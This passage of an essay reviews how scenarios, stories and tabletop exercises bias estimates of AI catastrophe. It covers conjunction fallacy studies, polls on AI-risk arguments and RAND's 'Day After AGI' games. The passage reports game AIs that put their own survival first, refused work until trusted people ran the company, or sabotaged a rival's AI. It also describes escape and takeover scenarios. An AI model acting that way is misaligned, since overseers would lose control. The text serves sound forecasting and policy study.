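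They think people naturally ask how likely an effect would be if the cause occurred, and that the answer then raises their estimate of the chance that both happen. Suppose an analyst gave the invasion a 2% chance, and the suspension a 25% chance if Russia invaded. The chance of both is 0.5%, but someone who has just thought "25%" may find it hard to go that low.

If the higher estimate is right, the chance of a suspension for any reason is at least 0.5%. The mistake may therefore lie in the lower estimate, from analysts who hadn't thought of Poland. The experiment shows that the two groups' answers are inconsistent, but not which group was closer to the truth. Similarly, a reader whose p(doom) rises after a detailed story about AI may have been misled by the detail, or may have learned about a danger they had overlooked.

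Extra details raise estimates mostly when they explain the outcome or suit the character. In another experiment, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at any age. When the researchers asked instead about the age of a second, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29%. Students also rated "bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" as less likely than either detail alone.

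Adding a motive is an especially effective way to make a scenario seem likely. In one study, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by probability. Some students' lists included the finding that he had killed one of his employees, while others' said he had killed an employee to stop them talking to the police. The students ranked the killing higher when it came with the motive, even though the motive could only make it less probable, since he could have killed for other reasons. Similarly, the particular goals that *AI 2027* gives its AIs make the story less probable, but many readers would have found it harder to believe in AIs that killed everyone for no stated reason.

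Detail can also make optimistic scenarios seem more likely than they are. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging odds from scenarios makes a careful plan seem too likely to succeed, because success follows from a series of likely steps, while failure can happen in many individually unlikely ways. A laboratory's detailed account of how it will keep a powerful system under control deserves the same suspicion as a detailed account of how the system escapes.

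### Whether it is a mistake

Each analyst in Istanbul saw only one of the descriptions, so none of them contradicted themselves. Tversky and Kahneman used the term *conjunction fallacy* only for the error people make when they compare both descriptions and still rank the two events together as more likely than one of them alone. In their most famous test, 142 students read about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Of the students, 85% said she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller.

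The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig argued that many such answers are sensible. In everyday speech "probable" can mean believable or well supported, and Linda's feminism is well supported. Someone who reads "Linda is a bank teller" beside "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" may also take the first to mean that she isn't a feminist.

Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule out such readings. When they changed the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, 57% still rated her being a feminist bank teller as more likely. They also ran a test that avoided the word "probable". Students could win $25 if the sequence of colours they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. 65% bet on green-red-green-red-red-red rather than the same sequence without its first green. The shorter sequence comes up whenever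 the longer one does, so it was the better bet. Presumably the longer one looked more typical of a mostly green die.

People who knew the subject also made this error. In a test of 103 hospital doctors, the doctors ranked the combination of a typical and an untypical symptom as more likely than the untypical one alone in 91% of their answers. Almost all of them confirmed they had understood the question as intended. When the researchers explained the error to another group of doctors, most seemed dismayed.

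The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers ask. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the second a higher figure. When they asked for numbers out of 100 men instead, only 25% did. In 2010 the economists Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin repeated the Linda problem and found an error rate of 58%. It fell to 33% when they paid for correct answers, and to about 10% among paid groups of three who could discuss the problem. Hertwig and Kahneman later ran experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. The effect still appeared in several questions about frequencies, including some that Hertwig had worded to remove the ambiguity, and the two men continued to disagree about what that meant.

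The critics are right that the 85% figure exaggerates how often people believe something impossible. But most of the remedies work by helping people compare the specific event with the general one. Readers of an AI scenario usually see only the story, as the analysts in Istanbul did, so they have nothing to compare it with unless they first write down how likely they think an AI catastrophe is by any route.

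### Picturing an outcome

Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely, even to someone who has read no new details about it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Those who imagined Ford winning thought a Ford victory more likely than the other group did, although the exercise had given neither group any evidence.

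People seem to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students were told it had familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others that it had symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who imagined having the familiar ones thought they were more likely to catch the illness, and those who tried to imagine the unfamiliar ones thought they were less likely to catch it.

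If the same is true of AI risks, people will tend to overrate the ones that resemble familiar disasters. Almost anyone can picture a terrorist using an AI to help start an epidemic. A gradual transfer of power to systems that nobody fully understands is much harder to picture, and people may underrate it for that reason alone.

*Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, by Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork, describes similar results from studies in which people explained an outcome instead of picturing it. People who explained why a football team might win a game then thought a win was more likely than did people who explained why it might lose. When people listed reasons both for and against an event, the side they considered first had more influence. A reader who sees the case for an AI catastrophe before the case against it may therefore give a higher estimate than one who reads them in the reverse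 order.

Experiments by Koriat and colleagues suggest that merely naming an outcome can make it seem more likely. They gave 30 students pairs of words and asked what percentage of people would say the second word on hearing the first. The average guess was 49.6%, and the true average was 9.4%. For weakly linked pairs, the students guessed about 62%, but only about 4% of people actually say the second word. Koriat and colleagues think that seeing the second word draws attention to whatever connects it with the first, so people forget how many other words could have come to mind.

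A forecaster who breaks an AI scenario into steps answers questions such as "If companies have strong incentives to build such systems, how likely are they to deploy unsafe ones?" If naming the next step leads the forecaster to overestimate its probability, the estimate for the whole chain will be too high. Yudkowsky's "multiple-stage fallacy" would make it too low, and the same forecaster could make both errors. The word experiment is weak evidence of how large the overestimate would be, because the true answers were all below 28%, which left far more room to guess too high than too low.

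### Unpacking

A writer can describe an event in general terms or list the ways it could happen, which psychologists call *unpacking* it. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed *support theory* to explain why the choice affects people's estimates. On their account, people attach a probability to a description of an event rather than to the event itself, and each description has some amount of *support*, the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

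P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where *s* stands for support. A list of specific possibilities usually brings more to mind than a general phrase that covers them all, so it has more support.

For example, suppose someone's support is 2 for the phrase "an AI catastrophe" and 18 for "no AI catastrophe", so they judge the chance of catastrophe to be 10%. If a report lists engineered viruses, failed power grids, accidental wars and loss of control, and their support adds up to 4.5, the estimate rises to 20%. If the report instead listed the ways things could go well, and that raised the support for "no catastrophe" from 18 to 30, the estimate would drop to about 6%. If it listed both sides in detail, the estimate would be about 13%, with the same evidence about AI as in the other three cases.

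Tversky and Koehler tested the theory on causes of death in the United States. On average, students thought 58% of deaths had natural causes, but their estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the estimate for the whole category was 32%, and the estimates for its parts added up to 53%. More than nine deaths in ten are natural, so unpacking the categories made the students' estimates more accurate for natural causes and less accurate for unnatural ones.

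Doctors do the same when they predict what will happen to a patient. In 1995 Donald Redelmeier and colleagues described a heart attack patient to 52 physicians and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these must happen, so the averages should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%.

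A general phrase can also hide real dangers. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a version without several major causes, such as ignition faults. To account for the missing causes, this group should have attributed 46.8% of failures to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%, so they mostly forgot what the diagram left out.

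An official who has only heard about AI escaping its operators may need a list of other routes to disaster to estimate the total risk reasonably. A superforecaster who gives AI extinction one chance in a million may have thought of one unlikely story and neglected the rest. The official should still make sure that the routes don't overlap, and should break down the good outcomes as carefully as the bad ones.

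Unpacking doesn't always raise estimates. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing typical examples, such as heart disease and cancer, barely changed people's estimates of the chance of dying from a disease. Listing less typical ones, such as pneumonia and cirrhosis, lowered their estimates, even though the question still included "any other disease". People apparently judged the whole category by the weak examples listed. A pamphlet on AI risk that opens with its strangest scenario could make readers less worried about all the others.

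Giving a probability for each route can lower estimates too. Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor reported this in 2023 as the "Unlikelihood Effect". In a series of experiments, people thought an outcome less likely after learning the small probability of each way it could happen, even when the researchers also told them the correct total. Adding another unlikely route sometimes made the outcome seem less likely, although it raised the actual probability. A report that splits a 5% risk of AI catastrophe into ten routes at 0.5% each might therefore reassure readers, while one that describes the same routes without numbers might alarm them.

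### Tetlock's experts and the future of Canada

Companies hire consultants to run scenario exercises partly in the hope that imagining several futures will cure overconfidence. Philip Tetlock tried such exercises on political experts and described the results in chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts worked through detailed stories about the break-up of Canada and about the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, according to an article on the economics website Econlib, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158%.

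Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, and foxes, who combine many ideas and readily criticise their own. Foxes usually make better forecasts, but they did worse in this exercise. It inflated their estimates most when they specialised in the country concerned. According to LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, the effect was also larger for stories about change than for those in which things stayed the same, and it grew as the stories became more detailed.

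The foxes' openness to new possibilities probably explains this. A specialist on Canada can think of many reasons why Alberta might leave after Quebec did, and a fox takes each of them seriously. Hedgehogs tend to dismiss such stories. Tetlock and Lebow (2017) found a similar pattern in judgements of the past in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, where experts strongly committed to a theory were more likely to reject the idea that history nearly turned out differently. That habit makes hedgehogs slow to learn from their mistakes, but it protected them in this exercise.

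LeCompte reports that when experts corrected estimates that added up to more than 100%, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original numbers, while foxes tended to keep the new proportions. Suppose an expert began with 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% for four possible futures, and the exercise raised these to 60%, 40%, 33% and 25%, which add up to 158%. Dividing each by 1.58 brings the total back to 100% and gives about 38%, 25%, 21% and 16%. The stories still affect these corrected estimates, since the least likely future has risen from 10% to about 16%.

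The exercise also led experts to raise their odds for events that didn't happen, though LeCompte says there is limited evidence that it made forecasts worse. A total of 158% is wrong whatever happened, but it is harder to judge whether an expert was wrong to raise the odds of Canada breaking up. Although the country stayed together, Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point.

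Careful, open-minded readers who know something about the subject may therefore be most at risk of being misled by AI scenarios. A policy adviser who studies five futures for AI could finish by thinking each one more likely than she did before. Writing down a probability for each of the five beforehand, and one for "something else", would at least let her see the change. Explaining how other outcomes could happen has also reduced the bias in some experiments, though Koriat and colleagues found that attempts to make people consider alternatives did little to reduce the inflation in theirs.

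### When fear makes the odds matter less

The effects described so far change how likely people think something is. Cass Sunstein describes a different problem, *probability neglect*, in which people who feel strongly about an outcome respond to how bad it would be and hardly at all to its probability, even if they know the odds. Their credence in an AI scenario stays the same, but how seriously they take the scenario no longer depends on that credence.

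In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid an unpleasant event. To avoid losing $20, a typical student would pay $1 if the chance was 1% and $18 if it was 99%. To avoid a painful electric shock, a typical student would pay $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. A 99-fold increase in the chance of a shock raised the payment by less than half.

Sunstein ran a small experiment with law students, who said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. The risk was one in a million for some and one in 100,000 for others. At each level of risk, some students read only that the cancer was fatal, and others read a gruesome account of how it kills. The gruesome account raised the average amount they would pay at both levels. Making the risk ten times as large raised the amount much less than tenfold with either description.

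Both experiments used hypothetical payments. Responding the same way to different probabilities also isn't always a mistake, since a precaution can require so little that it is worth taking at either probability. But if an official who has read a frightening story would support a ten-year halt in AI development equally strongly whether the story had a 0.001% or a 10% chance of coming true, the official is probably acting out of fear rather than judgement.

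### What AI stories and arguments do to people's views

Researchers have begun to test how people respond to warnings about AI, and have found smaller effects than the older experiments might suggest. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Each read one of four randomly chosen passages. One was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Another was a summary of the main safety worries by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading textbook on AI. The third was an older warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the fourth was a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention human extinction. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading.

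Participants' answers shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Aschenbrenner's passage had about the same effect as the magazine article, and participants found Russell's the most convincing of the four. One participant complained that a reading offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", so a dramatic style may make some experts distrust what they read.

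The study could easily have missed a real effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. If individual changes on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of one point, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences larger than about 0.8 points, which is a lot to expect from a five-minute read. Field also measured agreement with statements, not probabilities, so someone could go from 5% to 10% and still "agree" that researchers should be concerned.

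The answers people gave before reading are more informative. Of these respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A person can consistently think that others exaggerate a danger and that it still deserves work.

Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. People who knew terms from safety research were less likely to think the risks overstated. But the link between familiarity and concern was fairly weak, and people who already find the danger believable have more reason to read about it.

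AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a larger, more casual poll that did ask for probabilities. About 570 members of the American public took part in four rounds, with 500 in the main one. They estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or severely disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3%, from a starting average of 24%.

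One of the eleven arguments was a control. The pollsters presented it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked third from last at raising estimates, but AI Impacts thought it looked much like the other arguments overall. With about 45 people for each argument, the rankings are unreliable, but they are still a good reason not to read much into a 1.3% rise. Some people may change their answer simply because they are asked twice.

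In the first round, by contrast, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. In the main round, an argument that experts take the risk seriously did worst. A reader suggested that it mentioned a figure of about 5%, and that people who had started higher moved down towards it. If so, a message meant to alarm people reassured them because it contained a number, much as Karmarkar and Kupor would expect.

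Arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of hand, such as people using dangerous tools, raised estimates the most, and those about AI systems as a new kind of agent ranked lower. This fits the idea that people believe what they can picture, but participants may also have thought the arguments about human behaviour were better.

People's views shifted more after a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterwards. Of about 180 people there, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event. Their median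 estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

The 20-point rise in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which is 20 points when measured from the middle of each range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 kept the same answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their answer and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their answer, and two lowered it.

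The event had no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same people would have said after an hour with a persuasive sceptic or a novelist telling a frightening story. Attendees had chosen to hear a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and they may have been less impressed. Soares and Kestin also ran the survey on their own event. It is still plausible that newcomers changed their minds because they learned something, since people who already knew the arguments changed theirs much less. But newcomers are probably also the easiest to sway with a vivid story.

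Some of the best-controlled evidence comes from a study that used AI to help write stories about risks other than AI. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story about their own lives after a policy has failed. It asks about their circumstances, drafts an opening, and suggests continuations as they write. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and the stories began with a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers compared the system with an expert's story and with using the same system to write about an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity.

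Writers of the personal stories felt closer to the risk than readers of the expert's story, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. This means the average writer felt closer to the risk than roughly 64% of the readers. The effect on policy support was less consistent, at 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. The researchers suspect that people already had firm opinions about science funding but few about satellite security. As at Harvard, the effect was in most cases largest among people who knew least about the subject.

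Specific details had mixed effects. Some participants said the 14-month wait made the problem real to them, while others found it unbelievable. One thought the satellite story was "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Personal stories also led some people to think more about their own predicament than about the policy behind it.

The study's main measures didn't include probability, and people can feel close to a risk without thinking it likely. They may have supported more spending on satellite security because they now thought an attack more likely, or because they had just learned that card payments and navigation depend on satellites. The second would be a good reason to care more about an attack even if they thought it no more likely than before.

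### An experiment that could separate the effects

None of these four studies can show whether vivid writing changes minds without better arguments. Aschenbrenner's passage differs from Russell's in its claims as well as its style. The AI Impacts arguments each gave different reasons, and the Harvard audience heard reasons, stories and objections in a single evening. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared versions that differed in several ways at once. In the science experiment, the expert's story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, while the personal stories were about waiting for a doctor. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test personalisation separately from the scenario or the writing.

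A better experiment would vary the style and the reasons independently. Researchers could assign people at random to one of four texts of equal length:

| | No supporting evidence | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | States that an AI could copy itself out of a laboratory | Adds the results of a real test of whether models can do this |
| Vivid | Tells the same event as one engineer's night shift | Tells the same story and includes the test results |

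If the night-shift story raised estimates as much without the test results as with them, readers would be responding to how it was told. The vivid style would be harmless if only the results affected estimates. Detecting modest effects would take more people than Field had. If individual changes in p(doom) had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, finding a three-point effect of style would take about 400 people reading vivid texts and 400 reading plain ones. The same 800 people would be enough to test the effect of evidence, because half of each group would have read the version that included it.

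The vivid text would still combine detail, easily pictured events and fear, so the researchers would need further versions to separate their effects. They could add causes to the plain text without adding images, ask some readers to spend a minute picturing the event, and give others a more frightening account of the same outcome. To test for probability neglect, they could tell readers the risk was either 0.1% or 10% and ask how costly a precaution they would support. They should also include a vivid story in which AI turns out well. If it lowered estimates as much as the catastrophe story raised them, people's views would depend largely on which story they had read last.

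One more group should estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by any route without reading a story, while another estimates the chance of the specific catastrophe in the story. This would repeat the Istanbul experiment for AI, which none of the four studies did. If the average estimate were higher for the specific catastrophe, the two groups' estimates would be inconsistent, no matter how likely an AI catastrophe really is.

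To test whether stories make people's judgements better or worse, researchers need questions whose answers can later be checked. One group could read *AI 2027* and another a dry summary of its claims, and both could then forecast its milestones for the following year, along with some events it doesn't predict. If the full story helped people notice real possibilities, its readers should give higher odds than the other group mainly to events that then happen. If they gave higher odds to everything in the story, whether it happened or not, they would have made the same mistake as Tetlock's foxes.

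## Red-team and tabletop exercises

A fire drill might show a family that the back door is locked and nobody can find the key, which is a problem whether the chance of a fire this year is 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000. A *red-team exercise* similarly tests a plan by having people play opponents or look for failures, to find out where the plan would break if a scenario happened. (AI companies also use "red-teaming" to mean attacking a model with hostile prompts.) Most exercises about AI policy are *tabletop exercises*, in which players take roles and respond to an unfolding crisis.

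*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) points out that leaders seldom choose their crises. George W. Bush meant to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11, and Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions drew him back. "Assume the worst" is advice about planning, and an official can follow it while thinking the worst improbable. But a tabletop exercise puts players inside a vivid story for hours, and vivid stories tend to seem more likely, so the exercise could improve a plan while distorting the players' estimates of the scenario's probability.

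### How a session runs

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of short exercises called "Day After AGI". *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them in detail. Ten to 16 players act as the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Players speak for their assigned departments but needn't imitate anyone who has held the job. A session takes two hours and requires no preparation.

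The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, with politics and technology otherwise much as they are today. An expert briefs the players on a huge cyberattack that has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert, discuss the courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and agree on advice for the president. The second turn is set a week later. The attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls, which have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and the players must advise the president again.

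Many games have an umpire who decides what each move achieves. RAND's format hardly needs one, because the players get the prepared second turn whatever they recommended in the first. The AI Futures Project's game, which starts from the pace of progress in *AI 2027*, is much less scripted. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, describes playing the AI in a session with about a dozen players, including a US president, a chief of staff and one man who represented the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI became more capable every round. Dice rolls determined its values. It wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose.

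An open game depends heavily on the game master. One reader of *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* had played the AI Futures game and wanted it to respond accurately to creative strategies, but felt limited by how quickly the game master had to make rulings. The game lasted more than six hours, and the reader thought they had learned about as much from a different game that took an hour and a half.

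At the end of a RAND session, the facilitator asks players to judge their first decisions given what they now know. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to ask what could have prevented it. Notetakers record which questions the players got stuck on, what capabilities they wished they had, and what plans they thought someone should already have written. Analysts then compare the notes from different runs of the same scenario.

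### What the crisis exercises found

By October 2025, RAND had held 52 sessions of these exercises on nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. That is about 13 players per two-hour session. RAND's page, *"Day After" AGI Games*, now reports hundreds of simulations.

| Exercise | Sessions reported | Players | What they faced |
|---|---|---|---|
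| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 | A cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Not given | A race with China to build AGI |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 | A pandemic from an AI-designed virus |
| European exercises | 3 | 15–20 each | Criminals using a government-backed AI model |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Usually four teams | Several years of competition over AI |

In the Robot Insurgency sessions, the players' advice depended on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. Because they could hardly do both, they wanted the government to get better at tracing attacks quickly. They also looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

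Every group argued about the attacker's identity, which is unsurprising because the designers had withheld it. It is more informative that players in all four sessions doubted the United States could shut down a large number of vulnerable machines at once. They also didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect, and fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. People can check outside the game whether a better list exists, who has the authority to use it, and whether the machines' owners would respond if contacted. Such a gap would also matter in an attack by an ordinary criminal gang.

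Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises with more suitable players, who were senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed these exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. The officials played cabinet ministers whose government had publicly backed and funded the company behind FlowGPT, an imaginary AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards, which anyone could download, so restraining the first company no longer solved the problem.

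The ministers lost time debating whether they were in a national crisis, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as one. They could not independently assess FlowGPT and had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. Their agencies also lacked a basic survey of how exposed critical systems were, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario in which an AI company's claims caused similar trouble. China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company says it has already built it and wants immediate government support. Girven reports that players needed a credible technical check on that kind of claim.

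*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Players in the cyberattack scenario had asked for faster analysis of AI and more resilient infrastructure. In each case, they wanted whatever would have helped in the crisis they had just been through. Both requests may be sensible, but neither exercise can show how a government should divide its money between defending against viruses and defending against cyberattacks.

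Other official and company exercises have revealed less. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day exercise that the think tank ran with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025 for people from government, universities and business. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026) reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately rehearsing the political reaction to an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, power or water. OpenAI told Curi that it doesn't treat the scenarios in its exercises as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

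According to Curi, the companies' planning includes red-teaming for the worst case but focuses on educating members of Congress, who might legislate quickly after a disaster. A company could do well in such an exercise without learning how to stop an attack. Many insiders also told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, but rehearsing the aftermath doesn't make that forecast more credible.

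### Games about the race to build AI

Other games cover several years of competition instead of a single crisis. In Intelligence Rising, players usually form four teams representing governments, such as the United States and China, and technology companies. A game takes four to five hours. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that companies in the game tended to race each other, and often told governments that safety was a priority while neglecting it internally. Governments that thought they were losing sometimes used military force to stop whoever was ahead from deploying a transformative system.

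The AI Futures Project drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises in developing *AI 2027*, according to *AI 2027 — A Teaching Walkthrough*, an outside blogger's guide to the scenario. The games can reveal moves that an author working alone would miss, because each player is looking for an advantage. In one session, the American AI did something few authors would have planned. It refused to work on making itself more capable until people it trusted were running the company, though it was still willing to sabotage China's AI.

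A game can also test the plans of people who don't work on AI. *AGI animals wargame* describes a session in Warsaw in September 2025 with 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement. Moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly overrode their work in the game. Mass protest, one of the movement's standard methods, worked poorly against political crackdowns and governments' fear of unrest when war seemed possible. Even leaders who think war is unlikely can plan for what they would do if protest stopped working.

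### Working backwards from the event

Intelligence analysts have a technique called *high-impact/low-probability analysis* for dangers they consider improbable. The CIA's manual *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) tells analysts to define the event precisely, work out one or more plausible routes to it, and add triggers that could speed it up, such as a leader's sudden illness. For each route, they list signs that events are heading that way and things that could divert them. In "What If?" analysis, a related method in the manual, analysts assume the event has already happened and work backwards, stating what must have occurred at each stage.

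Suppose an analyst assumes that in 2028 an AI model escaped from a laboratory and is running on rented computers. Someone or something must have paid for those computers, and a large transfer of data must have got past the security staff when a copy of the model left the building. The analyst can now recommend watching for unexplained payments and unusual transfers. This would be worthwhile even if an escape is very unlikely, since a human thief would leave similar traces. The analyst should not conclude that an escape is more likely just because it is now easy to explain.

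A *pre-mortem* applies the same idea to a plan. The psychologist Gary Klein described it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until all are listed, and the leader uses the list to strengthen the plan. Team members who would feel disloyal criticizing the plan can instead compete to give the best explanation for the imagined failure.

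The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) proposes that anyone with a policy for advanced AI test it by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each government and company is acting in its own interest. For example, many people say that the United States must beat China to AGI. A story about that policy has to describe what the United States does in the year after it wins, while China hurries to build its own AGI.

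The test changed one of the project's own plans. The team was writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, and realised that each side would need to check that the other had stopped. Much of the technology for that didn't exist yet, so earlier in the story they added a crash programme to develop it. They then gave this work a higher priority in their real recommendations.

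Their treatment of legal liability is less convincing. They imagine a company that must choose between running an AI that may be plotting against it and losing its lead to China, and conclude that a law making developers pay for harm would help little. But they acknowledge that such a law could work well if the main danger were criminals misusing AI, because courts would still exist afterwards to make the company pay. Each policy's result therefore depends on the chosen scenario. To judge a modest policy, they suggest writing a story in which it matters, then asking how likely the story is and how contrived its events had to be. They are right to consider probability, since a writer can invent a scenario in which almost any law prevents disaster.

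### What exercises change

An exercise might change a plan, people's confidence in the plan, or their credence in the scenario. Researchers have measured the effect on confidence most directly. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who carried out a pre-mortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it or listed its strengths and weaknesses. This would be an improvement if they had been too confident, as planners often are. But the study couldn't show that the lower confidence was more accurate, because nobody knew how well the plan would have worked.

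A 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when they were told it was certain. Placing the event in the past rather than the future seems to have made little difference. Klein's article cited the study as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the correct reasons for it, and people who recommend pre-mortems often say the same. But the experiments measured how many reasons people gave and of what kind, not whether the reasons were correct. A longer list of possible failures is still useful, provided someone then works out which of them are real.

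The evidence on scenario planning is mixed. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after building several scenarios, which suggests that they had become less overconfident. But Tetlock's experts gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100% after working through scenarios. The same person could show both effects by considering a wider range of futures and then giving each one too high a probability.

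Shardul Phadnis and colleagues ran three field experiments in 2015 on how scenarios affect professionals' judgments of long-term transport investments. After working through a scenario, the experts tended to rate an investment higher if it would have been useful in that scenario and lower if it wouldn't. The researchers didn't find the general fall in confidence that advocates of scenario planning expect. Experts who used several scenarios came to favor flexible investments more. These results are consistent with RAND's exercises, where players' priorities matched the crisis they had just faced, although RAND didn't record what the same players would have asked for beforehand.

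Organisers of the AI exercises have mostly reported what players discussed and wanted, not how their probability estimates changed. Adler says the AI Futures game changed how he thinks about AI risk, but he already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. He gained the experience of trying to succeed as a misaligned AI, which could help him notice a weakness in a company's defences. The game is poor evidence about how often AIs will be misaligned, because he rolled dice to learn his character's values.

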